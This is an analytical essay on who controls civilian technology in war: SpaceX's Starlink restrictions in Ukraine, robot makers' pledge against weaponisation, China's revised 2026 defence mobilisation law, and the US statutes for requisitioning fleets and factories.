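The most serious allegation against a vendor in this war concerns late September 2022, when Ukrainian troops were advancing towards the southern city of Kherson. Reuters (2025), citing three people familiar with the command, reported that Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and long-range artillery struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official blamed the outage for the failure to surround Russian troops at Beryslav, although Ukraine later took the town.

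SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" without naming an error, and Musk had written in March 2025 that the company would never do such a thing. Two people who were in southern Ukraine at the time said they lost the connection, one for several hours and the other for several days, so the outage itself is fairly certain. The evidence for the order comes from the three unnamed sources, who believed that Musk feared a Russian nuclear response. Some senior American officials had the same fear.

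People often confuse this episode with one in Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had switched off coverage there to stop a Ukrainian attack on Russian warships. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to turn it on. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed. Refusing to extend coverage is still a decision about a military operation, but it does not cut off a link soldiers are already using.

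In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly that the company had taken steps to prevent Ukraine from using Starlink for drone attacks. SpaceX therefore admitted to limiting military use, whatever happened over Kherson. A few months later the US Defense Department signed a contract to pay for Ukraine's coverage, which also strengthened the American government's position between Ukraine and the company.

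### The measures against Russian terminals

SpaceX does not officially sell Starlink in Russia. But according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Russian troops obtained terminals through third countries, registered them to front men, and by the end of 2025 were mounting them on attack drones that could reach up to 80 km behind the lines. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, describes videos of strikes at 50 to 250 km.

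SpaceX could not switch the network off over the front without also cutting off Ukrainian troops (The Washington Times, 2026). By 31 January 2026, Ukraine and SpaceX had instead blocked terminals moving faster than 90 km/h, which stopped most drones but left terminals in trenches working. On 2 February Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced the next step, a "whitelist" of approved terminals that would be the only ones able to connect.

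Musk wrote on 1 February that the steps against Russian use of Starlink appeared to have worked, in a post reproduced by TechSpot. Four days later Fedorov said that Russian command had collapsed, according to UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working*. A source in the Ukrainian General Staff was more cautious, describing fewer attacks in some areas, in bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). Pro-war Russian bloggers provide better evidence because they had no reason to exaggerate a Ukrainian success, and The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* reports that they complained about losing Starlink.

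The whitelist also cut off some Ukrainian soldiers who had not registered their privately bought terminals in time. It was still more precise than DJI's no-fly zones, because it distinguished between owners as well as places. It depended on Ukraine being willing to give an American company a list of its army's terminals.

### The speed cap of October 2026

Ukraine's own drones ran into a speed limit eight months later. On 14 October 2026 they began to lose their connection to Starshield, SpaceX's more heavily encrypted military service. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that the limit was about 160 km/h that morning, fell to 60–80 km/h the next day and then rose again. Stanciuc (2026), in *'We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor'*, gives a range of 72 to 161 km/h depending on the unit and vehicle, so some of these changes may have been differences between units.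 A pilot in one corps lost the connection for up to 20 seconds at a time at just over 110 km/h. A commander said the limit had halted his unit's medium-range strikes.

President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine had tested terminals in other European countries and that they worked normally there. If so, the cap was a setting for Ukraine and not a general fault. Nobody has publicly established who chose it.

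- Musk said that the US government owned and controlled Starshield and that the military, and ultimately the president, decided any limits.
- Two American officials told reporters that the order came from inside the White House. One senior official said that it did not come from the president, according to Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink's operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026).
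- President Donald Trump denied that the White House was involved.
- Zelensky saw the cap as retaliation for Ukraine's refusal to stop bombing Russian oil refineries, as Ravid (2026), in *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*, reported.

The Ukrainian defence ministry said on 24 October that it was recording stable connections above 400 km/h. But two soldiers told Cook in mid-November that the speed cap was still in place (*The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, 2026). SpaceX denied any restriction and blamed a technical issue, but Zelensky did not believe this explanation. Musk said he had only closed a "loophole" through which Ukraine used civilian Starlink for lethal attacks, against Starlink's terms of service.

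The dispute was still open in early December. Vivdych's *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (2026) reports that NATO could not tell who had set the cap, which it describes as applying over occupied territory. Militarnyi's *Rubio* (2026) reports that the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said on 2 December that Starshield was not yet operational in Ukraine because the contracts were not final. That is hard to reconcile with a Ukrainian diplomat's statement a month earlier that the existing contract would run out in 2027, reported in The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* (2026). Rubio may have meant a new agreement.

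The cap hurt air defence most. Russia's jet-powered attack drones fly at about 400 km/h, and an interceptor held to 160 km/h cannot catch them. Ukraine's prime minister expected up to 6,500 of these drones in November, 12 times the number in August. Zelensky blamed the cap for successful strikes on electrical substations. The commander of one army corps said the changes had affected military operations only briefly and had done more harm to civilians.

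Ukraine had no technical way to overrule the decision. It could ask, bargain and appeal to American senators, some of whom criticised the White House. It had also asked permission for uses that a requisitioning army would expect to decide for itself. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says* reports that the defence ministry sought American approval, and more than $1 billion, to use Starlink inside Russia.

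### The promise not to arm robots

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter opposing the arming of general-purpose robots and promising not to let their own machines become weapons.

The signatories promised not to weaponize their own mobile robots or the software behind them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to look for technical features that could reduce the risk. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. The letter set no penalties, named nobody to check compliance and did not commit any company to disabling a robot that a customer had armed.

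Unitree's record since signing the letter is the most awkward. In 2023 US Marines test-fired a rocket launcher from a robot dog that appeared to be a Unitree model. In May 2024 Chinese soldiers showed a rifle-carrying robot dog, also apparently made by Unitree, during an exercise with Cambodia. The company said it did not sell to the Chinese military. That may be true, since anyone can buy these robots through a dealer. The letter does not require signatories to trace their robots, and Unitree does not appear to have disabled any after either incident.

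The other signatories do not appear to have sold armed robots. Boston Dynamics went further than the letter and backed a Massachusetts bill to restrict them. Open Robotics had less control over military use of its software, because the Robot Operating System it maintained was open source and already had a military branch. Ghost Robotics, an American company whose robot dog had carried a rifle at a trade show in 2021, did not sign the letter.

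The letter's signatories did not address requisition. If an army took a fleet of robot dogs and needed the vendor's engineers to arm them, the vendor would have to either break its promise not to help or disobey a legal order.

### A brake or a veto

The case for vendor control rests mainly on Melitopol and the whitelist. In both, someone with lawful control of the machines denied them to an invader, quickly and without violence. No army could have collected thousands of smuggled terminals by hand. A vendor that can update a whole fleet can also repair a dangerous fault before criminals exploit it. A company that sells to the public has some responsibility for how people use its products, and it cannot meet that responsibility if it loses all contact with the products once they are sold.

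The case against vendor control starts from the same power. If Reuters' sources are right, Musk's fear of escalation interrupted an offensive in 2022, with no public process and no explanation to the soldiers. Martha Lane Fox, a member of Britain's House of Lords, objected that Starlink's control "rests solely with Musk". The events of 2026 suggest that the problem extends beyond one owner. If the order came from the White House, as officials told reporters, government control of the switch did not protect Ukraine. The US military has itself faced a vendor's restrictions, in its 2026 dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on the use of Anthropic's models.

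Central control is also dangerous when nobody intends harm. On 24 July 2025 an internal software fault took Starlink down around the world, and a Ukrainian commander reported that it had failed along the entire front for about two and a half hours. An attacker who broke into a vendor's update system could likewise shut down every bus or robot the vendor had sold.

The main disagreement is about who should decide, and the cases partly settle it. Vendor control worked best in February 2026, when SpaceX and the Ukrainian government agreed on what to block and the government supplied the list, and worst in October, when the user learned of the limit when drones failed. A written rule about who may order a restriction, and how much notice they must give, would have helped more in October than a better terminal.

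For a state that plans to requisition civilian robots, where the vendor is based may matter more than what kind of company it is. The state has little power over a company abroad, and that company's own government may be ordering it to do the opposite.

### Loosening the vendor's hold

The simplest remedy is a contract in which the vendor promises not to cut the service. Italian officials considering Starlink wanted such a promise, and a person familiar with President Sergio Mattarella's views told Reuters that Musk's word was not enough. A contract lets a ministry claim damages after a cutoff, but damages don't restore a pilot's lost link.

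A fleet operator can limit the vendor's control by running the dispatch software, accounts and maps on its own servers and employing its own remote staff. The vendor would still supply updates and parts but could not halt the fleet quickly. This costs more, and vendors may resist because they would lose data from the machines. The operator can easily test the arrangement in peacetime by disconnecting the fleet from the vendor for a week and recording what fails. Ruter's firewall is a simpler version for machines that need little from outside systems.

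Under key escrow, the vendor deposits its signing key, its source code and the tools for building the software with a neutral third party, which releases them if the vendor goes bankrupt or a war breaks out. The army could then write and install its own software. But anyone who stole the key could take over every robot that accepts it, so each country's fleet would need its own key. The vendor could change the key in a later update, so someone would have to check the deposit after each release. Export law in the vendor's country might also forbid the handover. Even a complete deposit would take engineers weeks or months to understand, so the army would need people who had practised with it.

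Nobody can withdraw open software, such as the Betaflight program in many Ukrainian attack drones, because anyone may copy it. For the same reason, nobody can withdraw it from thieves or enemy armies. But a robot with open software may still need a satellite link or a closed sensor.

A state can reduce its dependence on one vendor by using several. Poland uses Starlink alongside other military and commercial systems, and its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, told Reuters that in wartime "you want redundancy". Starlink has few strong alternatives for satellite links. In mid-2025 the European OneWeb network, owned by the French company Eutelsat, had about 650 satellites against Starlink's 7,900. Interest in alternatives grew after the speed cap. Vivdych's *Starlink slowdown makes Ukraine's Shahed-hunting drone maker rethink air-launched interceptors* (2026) quotes a manufacturer's spokesman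 who said that companies more dependent on Starlink were worried and pointed to Eutelsat. Taiwan, where officials are uneasy about Musk's business interests in China, is developing its own network.

Local operation would suit a requisitioning army best because it keeps trained staff and working servers inside the country, but it would also help an invader who captured the depot. The machines at Melitopol were useless partly because what was needed to unlock them was kept elsewhere. An operator that keeps its keys on site would need a way to destroy them quickly and staff prepared to do so before leaving.

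## China's 2026 mobilization law

A foreign vendor can stop a machine that an army has lawfully requisitioned. China is less exposed to this risk than Ukraine because Chinese companies make most of the civilian drones, driverless taxis and humanoid robots used in China, and the state can give those companies orders directly. The National Defense Mobilization Law is the country's main law for calling on civilian resources in a war. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted a revised version on 28 August 2026, and it took effect on 1 October.

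China's revised defense mobilization law has 82 articles, up from 72 in the first version (Library of Congress, *China*, 2010). It defines mobilisation as action to "convert economic and social strength into national defense capabilities" against a threat, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). The 2010 law did not define the term, as the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (2026) noted.

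Much of the revision updates the law to match an earlier reorganisation. Xu Kui, a professor at China's National Defence University, described the background in an interview with *China National Defense News* (2026), a People's Liberation Army (PLA) newspaper. The Communist Party's leaders decided in 2019 to change how the armed forces and civilian authorities share the work of mobilisation. In October 2021 the Standing Committee temporarily changed how parts of the 2010 law applied, and promised to amend it once the reforms had settled. From late 2022 local governments opened new mobilisation offices, which now do much of the preparation.

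### Who can declare mobilisation

*《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), a copy of the adopted text on the Communist Party website 党建网, gives two routes to mobilisation. Under one, in Article 13, the Standing Committee decides on full or partial mobilisation when there is a threat to China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or development interests. The State Council (the cabinet) and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, propose the decision, the president issues the order, and the two bodies carry it out.

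Under Article 14, if a threat is direct and needs an immediate response, the State Council and the Central Military Commission may take the necessary mobilisation measures themselves and report to the Standing Committee at the same time. Neither this emergency route nor the ordinary one requires a declaration of war.

The emergency route probably allows requisition, though there is some doubt. In the April draft, the power to requisition began once the state had "decided to implement" mobilisation, which could mean a decision by the Standing Committee. But Article 14 covers the measures in the law generally, and Chinese courts are unlikely to stop the cabinet and the military command over wording.

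Of the five interests that can justify mobilisation, only "development interests" is new. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources* (2026) calls the wider grounds the key change and counts unity and security among the additions, but both already appeared in the 2010 law's statement of purpose, as JETRO's Japanese translation shows. 蕃新聞's *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修* (2026), a Taiwanese comparison of the two texts, interprets "development interests" as covering China's overseas interests, economic growth and technology supply chains, which is plausible, though the phrase is vague. China's National Defence Law has listed the same five interests as grounds for mobilisation since its 2020 revision, so the new law brought the two statutes into line.

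### Duties in peacetime

Article 10 requires organisations and citizens to prepare in peacetime for mobilisation. For most companies this will mainly mean giving the government information. Article 26 makes the survey of "mobilisation potential" part of the government's regular statistics and requires officials to keep the results up to date. Anyone the survey covers must supply true, accurate, complete and timely information. If officials still lack data after the state has decided to mobilise, the local mobilisation office may collect it directly, with the approval of its committee.

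China also has a register of civilian drones, which Ukraine lacked in 2022. Since June 2017, owners have had to register civilian drones of 250 grams or more under their real names. A regulation in force since January 2024 continued and extended this duty, and the aviation authority had more than two million drones registered by the end of that year. It is not publicly known whether mobilisation offices routinely receive the register, but the survey rules give them a basis for requesting it.

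Article 7 goes beyond surveys by requiring the state to set up a data service for mobilisation and allowing it to lawfully collect and use data "closely related" to mobilisation. Li Weihai, a law professor who spoke alongside Xu, said that this article and the clause on technology extend mobilisation from people, goods and money to data, computing power and network defence.

The law also places duties on manufacturers. The National Development and Reform Commission (China's planning ministry) and the Central Military Commission's staff draw up a catalogue of important products closely related to defence. The military can state its requirements for a product in the catalogue, and officials must consult the military before the design is final. The manufacturer must then build the product to standards that meet defence needs. Article 29 gives priority to advanced civilian standards and allows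 military ones only where the civilian ones fall short.

This approach is cheaper than conversion after requisition. The navy office that fitted out British merchant ships in 1982 often had no drawings of them. A Chinese drone maker with a product in the catalogue would have discussed radios and mounting points with the military before production. The law does not list the catalogue's products.

Companies assigned to produce or repair military goods in wartime have the heaviest duties. Under Article 47, they must keep stocks of equipment, materials, technology, data and software, form specialist teams and hold regular drills. Article 48 directs officials to help them develop dual-use technology and to bring civilian and military standards closer together.

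### Who has to serve

In Chinese law, defence service is civilian work that supports military operations, protects people from the effects of war or helps keep order. The rules in the April draft covered men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55, with exemptions for groups such as pregnant women, schoolteachers and care home staff (full text in NPC Observer, 2026). The age limits did not apply to people with special technical skills who were needed for particular tasks.

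The draft also listed organisations that must serve:

- transport, postal and telecommunications companies
- cybersecurity companies
- medical and food suppliers
- construction, energy and chemical companies
- operators of large waterworks and civilian nuclear plants
- news media, defence manufacturers and municipal services

These organisations must form support teams in peacetime and train them. If a team supports combat operations, the military commands it. Its members keep their normal pay, and the state provides benefits if they are injured or killed.

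Britain could not compel the crews of the ships it requisitioned in 1982 to serve and relied on volunteers. China could require a fleet's engineers and remote operators to work, which would solve much of the problem of working control if they did the work well. The list does not name AI developers or robot makers. Some would qualify as defence manufacturers or cybersecurity companies, and staff at any of these companies could be required to serve as individuals.

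### A requisition, step by step

The April draft set out the procedure in Articles 61 to 65. The adopted law has two more articles than the draft, so these are probably now Articles 63 to 67. Officials in Nanjing described much the same rules when explaining the new law to local companies on 27 November, according to the *Yangtse Evening Post* (2026).

1. The state decides to mobilise, and its reserves cannot meet the need in time.
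2. A unit of the armed forces, the armed police or the militia (China's part-time reserve force) submits a request.
3. The government of a county, or a higher authority, organises the requisition and orders owners to hand over what the unit needs.
4. The government registers each item and gives the owner a receipt.
5. If the military needs changes, the government arranges them with the military authorities, and a contractor works to the user's plan and deadline.
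6. When the military has finished with the item, the government returns it promptly, restoring its original function first if the contractor altered it.
7. The state pays "fair and reasonable" compensation if the item is lost or beyond repair, or if the requisition caused the owner direct economic loss.

The civilian government acts as the intermediary between the military unit and the owner throughout. This lets it spread the burden and compare competing requests, but adds a step when a unit is in a hurry. The law exempts homes, household necessities, and what care homes and children's institutions need for the people in them, though it would be hard to argue that a hobbyist's drone is a household necessity. Military Times' *China changes law to mobilize all resources in case of conflict* (2026) overlooks these exemptions when it says the armed forces would get "every possible resource".

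Under the draft, a company that refused or delayed a requisition, or obstructed the conversion of its property, would first get a deadline to comply. After that, the government could force it to comply and fine it, although the draft did not set the size of the fines. Officials could face discipline for failing to issue receipts, return property or pay.

The draft set no deadline for returning requisitioned equipment, whereas Ukraine's transport duty sets one of 30 days after demobilisation. The draft also limited compensation to direct losses, so a company that lost customers while the army had its fleet might not be compensated for that loss. Austrian law lets owners claim lost earnings.

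### Requisition and expropriation

The draft chapter covered only requisition. Before adoption, the legislature added expropriation, which transfers ownership to the state, and the chapter's title now includes both. The Nanjing briefing said the government could use either power when reserves ran short, but explained return and restoration only for requisitioned property.

Expropriation would better reflect what happens to small drones, which seldom come back. It would settle at the start who bears the loss, whereas under requisition the owner would have to wait until the government accepted that the drone was gone. The owner would still depend on the government's valuation, and Ukraine's experience suggests that valuations can be low and payments late.

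Before the revision, China's National Defence Law already allowed the state to expropriate or requisition equipment, vehicles and premises for mobilisation, with compensation for direct losses. The revision brings the more detailed mobilisation law into line with that general law. This may still matter in practice, since local officials tend to work from the detailed law.

### Drones, AI, data and software

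The words "drone", "unmanned" and "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the adopted law's first eight chapters or anywhere in the April draft. The closest provision is Article 8, which the legislature added after the draft. Under it, the state promotes the use of advanced technology in mobilisation and develops mobilisation forces in "emerging fields". Xu listed these as the sea, space, cyberspace, biology and AI. The Taiwanese comparison adds the "low-altitude economy", the Chinese government's term for business involving drones and flying taxis.

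Article 8 sets a policy but gives officials no new power over companies. The state did not need it to requisition drones, because they are "equipment", which the draft's definition of civilian resources covered. The article is more useful to ministries, which can cite it when they request funding or write detailed rules.

The chapter on military production explicitly covers data and software. Once the state has mobilised, companies that supply data, software, materials or energy for making and repairing military goods must put that work first. In other countries this would be a priority order. The state compensates those doing the military work for direct economic losses.

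The requisition chapter does not easily cover cryptographic keys, because the draft defined civilian resources as "facilities, equipment, premises and other materials". But officials could order a vendor to supply software as a priority to a workshop that was repairing or modifying drones for the army. They could also treat a refusal to unlock the drones as obstructing their conversion.

### What it would mean for a delivery-drone company

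Suppose a company in Shenzhen flies 500 delivery drones between fixed landing stations. Each drone carries a few kilograms for a few kilometres. In peacetime, officials conducting the mobilisation survey could ask the company for the number and condition of its drones, its battery stocks and the names and skills of its pilots. The military might also seek access to its maps and flight records under the data provision, and neither request would stop deliveries.

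A drone delivery company would probably belong to the transport or postal sector, so it would have to form a support team. Its drills might involve flying medicine to a hospital with the mobile network switched off, which would show more about the fleet's military value than a survey would.

After mobilisation, a county government could requisition all 500 drones and hand them to an army unit. But the drones would be programmed only for the routes between the company's stations and would take their instructions from the company's servers. The state would do better to leave the fleet with the company and call up its service, with its own staff, for work behind the front. It could do this through the support team, without a requisition.

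Taking the company's drones would make sense if the army wanted to convert them, perhaps to drop supplies to forward positions. The government would then need the vendor's software and a workshop, and the law would help it get both. The draft also added radio to the sectors the state may control after mobilisation, so the state could restrict radio use in the area. That could clear frequencies for military drones, but it could also ground the company's drones.

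China would depend on its factories to replace lost drones. Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, by Molloy's estimate. At that rate, all two million drones on the Chinese register would last about ten months, and less in practice because many are unsuitable or broken. China makes around 70 per cent of the world's civilian drones, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, and could keep more of them at home by restricting exports. The law's production chapter therefore matters more for drones than its requisition chapter.

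### Ferries in landing exercises

China does not appear to have declared mobilisation under either version of the law. The best evidence of how it would use civilian equipment comes from exercises, above all those with roll-on/roll-off ferries, which vehicles can drive on and off. The Institute for the Study of War describes the PLA's small military sealift as a major limit on the troops and equipment it could land on a beach. An invasion of Taiwan would need many more ships than the navy's landing fleet has.

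In the summer of 2020 the PLA used the Bang Chui Dao, a 15,560-ton civilian ferry, in a landing exercise. An ordinary ferry ramp rests on a quay and cannot hold a heavy vehicle over open water, so engineers had fitted the ship with a stronger ramp that the crew could lower into the sea. Amphibious vehicles could then drive off and swim ashore. The conversion was small, but planners had to choose the ship in advance.

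Later exercises involved more ships. Reuters used tracking data and satellite images to follow 12 civilian vessels in a landing exercise on the Guangdong coast in August 2025. They included vehicle ferries and flat-decked cargo ships, and some of the cargo ships unloaded vehicles straight onto the beach. This is more useful than swimming vehicles ashore, because most army trucks cannot swim. China has also built barges that stand on the seabed on legs and link together into a pier, which ferries could use where there is no port.

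Twelve ships is far fewer than the 50 or so that Britain took into service for the Falklands War in 1982, and a war over Taiwan would need many times that number. Summer exercises without enemy fire also leave out the hardest conditions. The loss of the Atlantic Conveyor showed how vulnerable such ships are without decoys and escorts. But the Chinese crews have practised loading tanks and working with soldiers, which the British crews had to learn on the way to the Falklands.

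Legally, these exercises are closer to preparation than to requisition. China has had technical standards for building military features into new civilian ships since 2015, and a transport law that took effect in 2017 provides for support fleets within large shipping companies. The ferry owners are state-owned or depend on the government's goodwill, so the arrangement works much like a contracted reserve, although the owners are less free to decline than U.S. airlines are. Article 66 of the April draft would let the armed forces requisition property for exercises under separate rules set by the State Council and the Central Military Commission. Those rules, rather than the new law, would determine an owner's compensation for a ship used in an exercise.

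According to the Institute for the Study of War, China has also shown it can fit civilian ships with drone-launching systems, and some PLA writers want to use armed cargo ships for reconnaissance and strikes.

### Militia units with commercial drones

Local authorities and companies form militia units from their own residents and employees, who train for a few days or weeks each year. Many units now have drone teams. Chinese military media have shown these teams searching for missing people, mapping floods, patrolling borders and carrying supplies to troops in exercises, often with the same camera and crop-spraying drones that civilians use. Some teams belong to surveying or farm-service companies, so one company supplies the drones, batteries and pilots.

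There is no public count of these teams, and a rescue video is weak evidence that their pilots can fly well under jamming. Still, the teams supply pilots who are already on a list, with a commander and some practice working with soldiers. The Ukrainian army lacked such pilots at the start of 2022, and Ukraine's volunteers had to build those links during the war.

In early 2018 the PLA air force's logistics department also used drones belonging to the courier SF Express and the retailer JD.com in a resupply exercise. The companies' own systems flew the aircraft, which suggests that the air force was considering buying or calling up a delivery service.

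The revised law should widen the pool of people the state can mobilize. It replaces the chapter on reservists with one on "reserve personnel", a broader group that includes militia members and specialists who have registered for military service. The state will now reserve technical specialists through their industries instead of through special geographical zones, so a drone engineer could be listed through an employer or trade body. Li described this as a shift from choosing reserves by status to choosing them by ability.

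### A wider power or a tidier law

The three versions of the text help to settle part of the argument over how much has changed.

| | 2010 law | April 2026 draft | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security | Adds development interests | Same as the draft |
| Emergency measures by the cabinet and military command | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Taking property | Requisition | Requisition | Requisition and expropriation |
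| Data | No data service | Data service | Data service, with a power to collect and use data |
| Emerging fields | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Article 8 |
| Companies' duty to answer surveys | Not spelled out | Penalty for refusal | Express duty |

The law lets the state act before a war starts, because it covers "direct threats" to the five interests. The Institute for the Study of War believes this is new, but the 2010 law already had the emergency clause for direct threats. The institute also reads "expropriate" as replacing "requisition", which would imply wider and more permanent control. The new chapter keeps both powers. The institute's concern about permanent control is still better founded than its claim about acting before a war, since a local government can now cite the mobilisation law itself when it takes ownership.

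Samantha Hoffman, an analyst of Chinese security policy, thinks the technology provisions largely reflect changes already under way. In *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, she argues that putting them into law is still significant because it makes companies directly answerable to wartime planning. In her view, Chinese AI models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 now exist within a legal system that treats them as assets to mobilise. She was writing about the draft, before the legislature added expropriation and Article 8.

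Her account fits the legal history better, but it may overstate the present burden on an AI company. Unless the state has given the company a wartime production task or put its product in the catalogue, its main peacetime duty is to answer surveys. The data provision could change that, depending on how officials define data "closely related" to mobilisation. According to China Daily, officials have promised supporting rules, which will probably settle the question.

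Chinese officials and state-approved scholars stress modernisation and legal order. Xu argues that the state must be able to gather resources quickly but also needs strict limits on its power. The text includes some limits, such as receipts, exemptions and penalties for officials. Datenna (2026), a company that analyses Chinese industry, reports that the adopted law also requires special measures, such as controls on transport and communications, to be necessary, reasonable and timely. These limits would protect an owner more against a careless county official than against the central government. As Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* points out, Chinese courts are not meaningfully independent of the Communist Party.

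Foreign companies have particular reason to worry. Yang Tai-yuan, who heads a Taiwanese security association, told Radio Taiwan International that the law is "essentially giving them a blank check", since it could apply to any company operating in China. The draft obliged "any organisation" to accept a lawful requisition, as the 2010 law had. Kwiatkowski, in *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*, compares the revision with Russia's improvised measures after 2022, including its "temporary management" of Danone's and Carlsberg's local businesses. He advises companies to reduce their exposure before a mobilisation order. That is sensible for a foreign robot maker with a factory in China, which could lose the plant and its stock. However, Russia did not need a mobilisation law to take over the two businesses.

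Chinese researchers are less confident in the system than many foreign commentators are. A report from the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that the country's drone industry could meet only 60 per cent of wartime needs, according to Domino Theory. The exact figure means little because it depends on what kind of war the researchers assumed. An article from Dong Fang Hong, a defence think tank in Beijing, blamed most of the shortfall on the difficulty of mobilising civilian firms. If this diagnosis is right, China's difficulty is finding and organising what it already has, and the surveys, common standards and drills will help more with that than the power to expropriate.

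## What United States law allows

China's mobilisation law puts surveys, production orders and requisition in one statute, while American law spreads similar powers over several acts from different wars, each of which applies to a different part of a company. An invented example shows where the gaps are. A company runs 2,000 driverless taxis in six American cities. It buys the cars from a carmaker, fits the sensors and computers in its own workshop, writes the software and employs the remote staff who help cars that get stuck.

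| Power | When the President can use it | What it reaches at the taxi company |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 2644 | In time of war | All or part of the taxi network |
| 10 U.S.C. 4882 | In war, or when war is imminent | New products, and the workshop if the company refuses an order |
| Selective Service Act, section 18 | When national security requires prompt delivery | Articles for the armed forces, and the workshop if the company refuses |
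| Defense Production Act, Title I | When national defence requires it, until 11 December 2026 | Rides and other services the company sells |
| Defense Production Act, Title II | Never: it lapsed in 1953 | Would have reached the cars |

The President needs only a proclamation to requisition merchant ships, but the statute that allows this doesn't cover land vehicles. As a result, no federal statute now in force clearly lets the President order a company to hand over its cars unless the country is at war.

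### Taking over the network

The closest fit for a taxi fleet is section 2644 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Control of transportation systems in time of war*. It lets the President, acting through the Secretary of Defense, take over "all or part of any system of transportation", but only in "time of war". He may use the system to move troops and war material, or for other purposes related to the emergency, and may exclude other traffic as far as necessary.

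Congress gave the president the power to take over transport systems in wartime in an army spending act of 29 August 1916, when the United States was still neutral. By late 1917 the country was at war, and freight had jammed the railways serving the eastern ports. On 26 December President Woodrow Wilson used the act to take over the railways and put his Treasury Secretary, William McAdoo, in charge. The companies' own staff kept running the trains. In March 1918 Congress passed a law promising to pay each company its average operating income for the three years to June 1917. The government returned the lines in March 1920, after losing more than $1 billion on them.

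A network of driverless taxis fits the word "system" well, because the cars need depots, chargers, dispatch servers, maps and remote staff to work as transport. Wilson also read the word broadly. His proclamation covered shipping lines owned by the railways and reserved the right to take city tramways later. The government has also run fleets of road vehicles. In August 1944, President Franklin Roosevelt used several wartime powers to take over 103 Midwestern trucking firms during a wage dispute.

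A company could argue that Congress meant only carriers that serve the public. That argument would hardly help a taxi company, but it might help a supermarket that delivers its own groceries by robot. Humanoid robots that stack shelves and a surveyor's camera drones are not a transport system on any ordinary reading.

"Time of war" is harder to interpret. Congress last declared war in 1942, and the United States has fought several large wars since. President Harry Truman used the 1916 act to take the railways in August 1950, two months into the Korean War, but the country was still formally at war with Germany and Japan, so this is a weak precedent for using the act in an undeclared war. The highest military court has read the phrase both ways in other laws. In 1968 it treated Vietnam as a time of war when it applied a deadline for prosecutions, and in 1970 it held that Vietnam was not one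 for the purpose of trying civilians.

The wording of neighbouring statutes supports a narrow reading. Congress included "or when war is imminent" in the statute on factories and "national emergency" in the one on ships, and it could have used similar language here. A taxi company would therefore have a serious argument against a takeover in an undeclared war.

In a declared war, section 2644 would solve much of the problem of working control, because the government could take the control room and servers along with the cars, and the company's staff could keep running them, as railway staff did in 1917. The law is less clear if another firm supplies the software. A court would have to decide whether that firm, or only its servers, is "part" of the taxi company's system.

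### Orders to factories

Section 4882 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Industrial mobilization*, covers manufacturing. In war, or when war is imminent, the President may order products from any person or manufacturing industry that usually makes them or is capable of making them. The company must fill the order ahead of its other work. If it refuses, or won't supply the products at a price the government thinks reasonable, the government may seize its plant and run it. The government pays the owner a fair rent. Anyone who fails to comply can go to prison for up to three years.

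The President could use this power to order 500 driverless cars from the taxi company's workshop, since the company is clearly able to fit them out, and could seize the workshop if the company refused. The power doesn't extend to the taxis already on the road, because they are neither a plant nor new products. It also works poorly for software. A program may count as a "product", but if the army seized the programmers' office, it would get their computers and perhaps a copy of the code, without anyone who understood it.

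Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 is less familiar and applies even in peacetime. It lets the President place compulsory orders for articles that Congress has authorised for the armed forces, and seize a plant, mine or other facility whose owner refuses. Like section 4882, it covers what a factory can make but not what an operator already uses. That limit matters less for small drones because, as Ukraine found, the supply of new drones soon matters more than the stock in civilian hands. American powers over factories are also broader than those over fleets.

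### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 for the Korean War. Three of its seven titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Title I covers priority orders, Title III covers financial help for producers, and Title VII covers general matters, including the power to demand information from businesses.

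Title II of the Defense Production Act was the requisition power that would most naturally have covered a robot fleet. It let the President take equipment, supplies and materials needed immediately for national defence, after trying to get them on fair terms by other means. An owner who disputed the government's valuation received three-quarters of it at once and could sue for the rest. Congress let Title II lapse in 1953, as the Korean War was ending, and has never restored it.

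The government turns an ordinary order into a priority order under Title I by attaching a rating. The rating also binds the company's suppliers, who must put parts for the order ahead of unrated work. The company isn't liable to other customers for the resulting delays. The Pentagon rates hundreds of thousands of orders a year. Wilfully breaking the rules is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

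The Commerce Department's regulations also let a company refuse a rated order for certain reasons. It may refuse if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item it doesn't sell or a service it doesn't perform. It may also refuse to supply an item that it makes only for its own use, if it hasn't filled an order for one in two years. The taxi company sells rides but not cars. The Pentagon could therefore probably order several thousand rides a day between a base, a port and a hospital, ahead of the public, but the company could probably refuse to hand over any cars.

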